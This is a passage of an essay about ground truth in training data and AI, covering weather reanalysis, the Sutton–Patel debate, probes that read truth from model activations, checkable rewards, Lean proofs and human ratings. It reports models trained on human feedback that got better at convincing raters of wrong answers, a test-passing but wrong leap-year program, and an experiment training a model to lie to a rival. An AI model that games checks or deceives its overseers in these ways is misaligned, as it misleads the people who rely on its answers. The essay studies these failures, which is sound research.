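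The choices behind ERA5 still affect its accuracy in ways meteorologists know about. Its rainfall figures depend heavily on the physical model and have known errors, so GraphCast's developers left rain out of their main evaluation. The supply of satellite data has also changed greatly over the decades, which can make ERA5 show trends that never happened in the atmosphere. ERA5 can therefore be excellent data for training a model to forecast next week's weather, but researchers need to be much more careful when using it as evidence about changes since 1940.

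Weather is a favorable case. The physical equations are well known, new observations arrive all the time, and a forecast doesn't change the path of a storm. A model that predicts asylum decisions has none of these advantages. Most text also never goes through anything like the reanalysis's correction against fresh measurements. GraphCast does show that a model can learn from thoroughly constructed data and still be right about the weather, which nobody constructed. But because the reanalysis has physics built into it, GraphCast doesn't show that observations alone would have been enough.

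### Reliable for what?

Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that reference datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, and reply that different choices would have led to different datasets. That is true, but two different datasets can both be right, like the two maps of Mars, one with 14 kinds of terrain and the other with five. The reply answers the objection only when the datasets disagree about the same thing.

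Doctors disagree with each other about the same image, and sometimes with their own earlier judgment, so one doctor's label can't be the fact itself. This counts against the view that an expert is an "oracle" who always gives the right answer, or a "sensor" who records it neutrally. The patient may still have a tumor, though, and a tissue sample may show which doctor was right.

They also reject the idea that more data, or more kinds of data, could remove the role of human choices. They are right, but more data can reduce how much a particular choice matters. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new sets. Högberg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that small choices in sampling can greatly change a score. But the models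 that had done best on the old photographs generally also did best on the new ones.

Högberg and colleagues want developers to ask about a model's "situated reliability", meaning where and for what purpose it is reliable, instead of whether it is reliable in general. They suggest building several reference datasets for the same problem and comparing the results. They answer the objection that this would be too much work by saying that the work is necessary for people to use models properly.

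This position is more useful than the paper's title suggests, and a realist can accept it. "This model works on unprocessed scans from these hospitals" is a claim about the world that can turn out to be false. The situation can also be very broad. GraphCast's covers the whole planet, though only for some variables and about ten days ahead.

The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli takes a related position in her work on how biologists share data. On her relational account, an object becomes data when people treat it as possible evidence for some claim and can pass it on to others, not because of any intrinsic property. *Culture, Theory, Data* similarly describes historical sources as things people have made that become data when someone provisionally accepts them as given for the sake of an argument.

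Gitelman's collection discusses the newspaper advertisements that slaveholders placed before the American Civil War to find people who had escaped. The abolitionist sisters Sarah and Angelina Grimké helped to collect thousands of clippings from Southern newspapers and used such advertisements as evidence of the cruelty of slavery. An owner who described a scar or a brand wanted readers to recognize the person, so he had a good reason to be accurate, and he had no wish to help abolitionists. His purpose shaped what he wrote and also made the advertisement more credible as evidence of the injury.

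On Leonelli's account, it makes little sense to ask whether a dataset is true as a whole. The readings from the sinking pier are good evidence of when high tide comes but bad evidence of how fast the sea is rising. Similarly, newspaper articles can be good evidence of what editors considered important but bad evidence of how often planes crash. The tide and the crashes still don't depend on who is asking. But a model trained on the readings or the articles isn't given information about which claims they can support, so unless other data reveal the difference, it will learn the wrong rate of sea-level rise from the pier as readily as the right time of high tide.

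## What do checks from outside the data add?

A surveyor with a second instrument can discover that the pier is sinking, and anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks language models learn without any such check. "There's no ground truth in large language models," he said in Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

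### Two kinds of wrong prediction

Sutton uses "ground truth" to mean what actually happens after a learner predicts or acts. An infant, for example, waves a hand, sees the result and adjusts. Sutton holds that knowledge consists of statements about a learner's stream of sensations, actions and rewards, so the learner can always test it against what comes next. A language model learns what people said in various situations, and nothing in its training shows whether they were right to say it. He grants that such a model can predict what a person would say, but denies that it can predict what will happen.

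Patel objected that in next-token prediction, a model does make a prediction and update when surprised. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which "the episode is a token long", and argued that imitation can help models learn from ground truth afterwards.

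Patel uses "ground truth" to mean the next word in the training text, while Sutton uses it to mean the state of the world. If a travel blog wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and a model predicts "Canberra", the model has mispredicted the text even though its answer is correct.

Sutton's claim is too broad for some kinds of data. When a model predicts the next reading of a tide gauge, the target is the actual water level, apart from the gauge's errors. Text also contains the output of computer programs and the results of chess games. Sutton's narrower point is stronger. In this kind of training, the next item is the same whatever the model predicts, so training never shows what would have followed from a different answer. Once training ends, unexpected results no longer change the model's parameters. Patel pointed out that a model can abandon a failing approach halfway through a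 math problem, but what it learns that way is lost when the conversation ends.

Imitation can also pass on the results of other people's checks. Patel's example was Arctic seal hunting, which is too complicated for anyone to work out alone. Young hunters copy their elders, whose methods come from generations of trial and error. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

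### Searching a model for the truth

If training text contains the results of many earlier checks, a model may represent which statements are true even when it writes false ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find this information without giving their method any correct answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

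Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives it to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the activations each time and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the answer word itself matters less. A linear probe then turns the two sets of activations into two probabilities, p₁ that "Yes" is true and p₂ that "No" is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

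(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so it can't determine which side is "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. Choosing it that way requires some labels, though they also outlined a way to decide without them.

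Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7 percent. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. This did not mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. So a model's activations can contain better answers than its output.

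Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can be written as h, which is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe sets p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h, its probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. Its loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, although it detects only that property.

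The proof shows that such probes are possible, but a linear probe can find a property only if the network represents it in a simple form. The researchers tested probes in practice on film reviews, where the correct answer was whether the review was positive. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion.

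More recent results are just as uneven. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tried the method on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. The method was 99 percent accurate on simple statements about cities but only 54 percent on whether one sentence follows from another. They found that it fails on datasets where the paired statements don't isolate a single contrasting property.

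Even correct labels may not settle what a probe measures. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the opposite. He then trained a probe to read the true number, using only conversations with the ally. The probe got almost everything backwards in conversations with the rival. With an ally, the true number always matches the answer the model is expected to give, so the labels could not show which one the probe was tracking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked every test case correctly, though it may only have read a copy of the number, which was stated in the prompt. The experiment still shows why a test of truth has to include cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

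### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a team that included Burns, proposed a stronger test than agreement between a statement and its negation. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole batch of claims as true or false and looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

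P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label given the other claims and their labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from the rest. The second part rules out contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same math problem true. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, especially early on.

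The researchers then trained models on these labels and compared their accuracy with that of the earlier method and of models trained on labels from people or answer keys:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherence maximization | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

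The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods did about as well on small training sets. On two tasks with more than ten times as many examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the simple methods mostly didn't raise it. They also think information leaked into the test of misconceptions. The rule against contradictions revealed to the algorithm which answers to a question shared a correct label, so one obviously false answer could reveal that the others with its label were false too.

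They also had trouble reproducing the original results. On the task of choosing the more helpful response, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the algorithm finished. Someone with the correct answers could have stopped it at the peak, but the method is meant for people who don't have them.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested contrast-consistent search and a variant of Wen's algorithm that needs less computation on harder data. One dataset contained statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly all the methods sorted them mainly by political leaning. No method was reliable on all the challenges. The researchers warn that such failures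 could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to compare with.

Coherence can also recover a group's point of view. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used Wen's algorithm to infer how different political groups in the United States typically answer survey questions. A model predicted other answers with 81.9 percent accuracy when given examples with the inferred answers, and 81.0 percent when given examples with the real survey answers. The method improved predictions for both Democrats and Republicans. Where the two parties contradict each other on a matter of fact, at least one coherent set of answers must be wrong.

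*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain both the successes and the failures. It argues that the information that seems to come from nowhere is already in the pretrained model. Its guarantee of accuracy depends on how closely that model approximates the process that generates the correct answers. A model trained on the geology books of 1940 would presumably label "the continents move" as false, because that label would be the most coherent with what it had read. Methods like these can draw out knowledge that a model doesn't reliably express, but they can't correct an error that runs through everything the model has read.

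### Rewards for being right

A check from outside the text can correct such an error by changing which answer scores best. In the example of the 100 documents about bats, the model minimizes its loss by giving "blind" a probability of 0.7 and "sighted" 0.3. Suppose the model is then asked about bats' eyesight and gets one point if its answer agrees with an experiment on real bats. If it answers "sighted" with probability q, it earns q points on average, so it scores highest by always answering "sighted", even though "blind" is more common in the documents.

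A model can only receive the reward if it sometimes gives the right answer. This is Patel's best argument for starting with imitation. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, and training can then make that solution more likely. A program that produced letters at random would almost never get a reward to learn from.

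Rewards of this kind work well for mathematics with known answers and for computer code. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a text-prediction model on problems where a program could compare the final answer with a stored one or run the model's code on test cases. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. Wen and colleagues cite research from the same year suggesting that such training mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach if given many attempts. Even so, the reward, not an answer's popularity, determined which solutions became more likely.

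Running a program shows what it does, but people choose which inputs to test. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every year divisible by four would pass, so training on these tests would reward it even though it wrongly classifies 2100 as a leap year.

Laboratories provide similar checks more slowly. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. They used it to rank thousands of other molecules and tested 99 of the most promising, of which 51 inhibited the bacterium's growth. The researchers chose the cutoff for inhibition, but the amount of growth did not depend on their judgment. They added the new results to the training data, so the network could also learn from its 48 wrong predictions.

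Acting on the world can settle questions about causes that observation leaves open. A robot could force the weather station's barometer needle down on randomly chosen days and see whether storms became more common. Sutton's case is strongest here because a model that only predicts the station's records can't run this experiment, though it could learn from someone else's report of one.

Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner has to keep updating its approximations. An agent trained in a simulator gets real feedback about the simulator, so it also learns any mistakes the simulator's programmers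 made about the world.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He told Patel that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, because working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. A year later, mathematics provided the clearest examples of AI systems being right about something they could not have learned from any text.

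One was the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how strongly waves can focus. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's models produced a proof on October 18, 2026, and a version in the programming language Lean was ready the next day. The company published both. In a Lean proof, every step must follow from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel has no information about what mathematicians believe, so its result would have been the same even if every web page had called the conjecture false.

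The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI's system again produced its proof in Lean. Researchers had generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had used it as a premise. If the system had only repeated the prevailing view in its training text, it would have supported the hypothesis.

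These checks show that the finished proofs are correct, but not how the models were trained or whether their training used similar checks.

Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For example, "n − 1 is less than n" is true of every ordinary number. But Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0, and the statement fails for n = 0. Someone who carelessly translated the claim using natural numbers could get a valid disproof of the formal version, even though the original is true. A person who understands the original problem has to compare it with the formal statement.

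This was a practical concern after an earlier OpenAI release, which covered 372 problems and is described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results in *On mass-produced math*. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Where there was no complete Lean proof, people still had to read the argument to check that it was correct.

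A formal proof may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches that sphere in a stricter sense that involves smoothness. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Lean did not check this broader claim.

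A proof can't replace measurements either. The local smoothing theorem is about solutions of an equation. We would have to measure the waves in a particular harbor to learn whether they follow that equation closely enough for the theorem to apply.

### When people are the check

Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be settled by a Lean proof, test case or laboratory experiment. Wen and colleagues note that most tasks lack rewards that can be checked automatically, so developers often rely on people to rate a model's answers.

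Ratings come from outside the training text, but they aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose each of 100 raters rewards the answer they believe, and 70 of them believe that bats are blind. "Blind" then earns 0.7 points on average and "sighted" earns 0.3, so the model scores highest by always answering "blind". Before this training, it would have said "sighted" 30 percent of the time. If the raters look up the answer first, the same procedure will teach the model to answer "sighted" every time. So ratings can correct a common misconception or make it worse, depending on how the raters reach their judgments.

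The problem is worse when raters don't have enough time to check an answer. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. The models became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. On the passage questions, raters approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often than before the training.

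The same difficulty remains when a model replaces the raters. In a 2025 study, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of a Claude assistant, one with rewards based on human labels and one with rewards based on the coherence method. The two scored about the same on average, but the version without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model scored the answers, so the scores measure how well each assistant met that model's standard, which could be wrong.

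For some questions, giving raters more time, better sources or experimental results can improve the check. For others, such as what a general was thinking before a battle in 1745, there may never be new evidence. A historian can rule out some explanations by comparing letters and diaries, but if the surviving documents fit two accounts equally well, rewarding a model for choosing one only teaches it which one the historian prefers.
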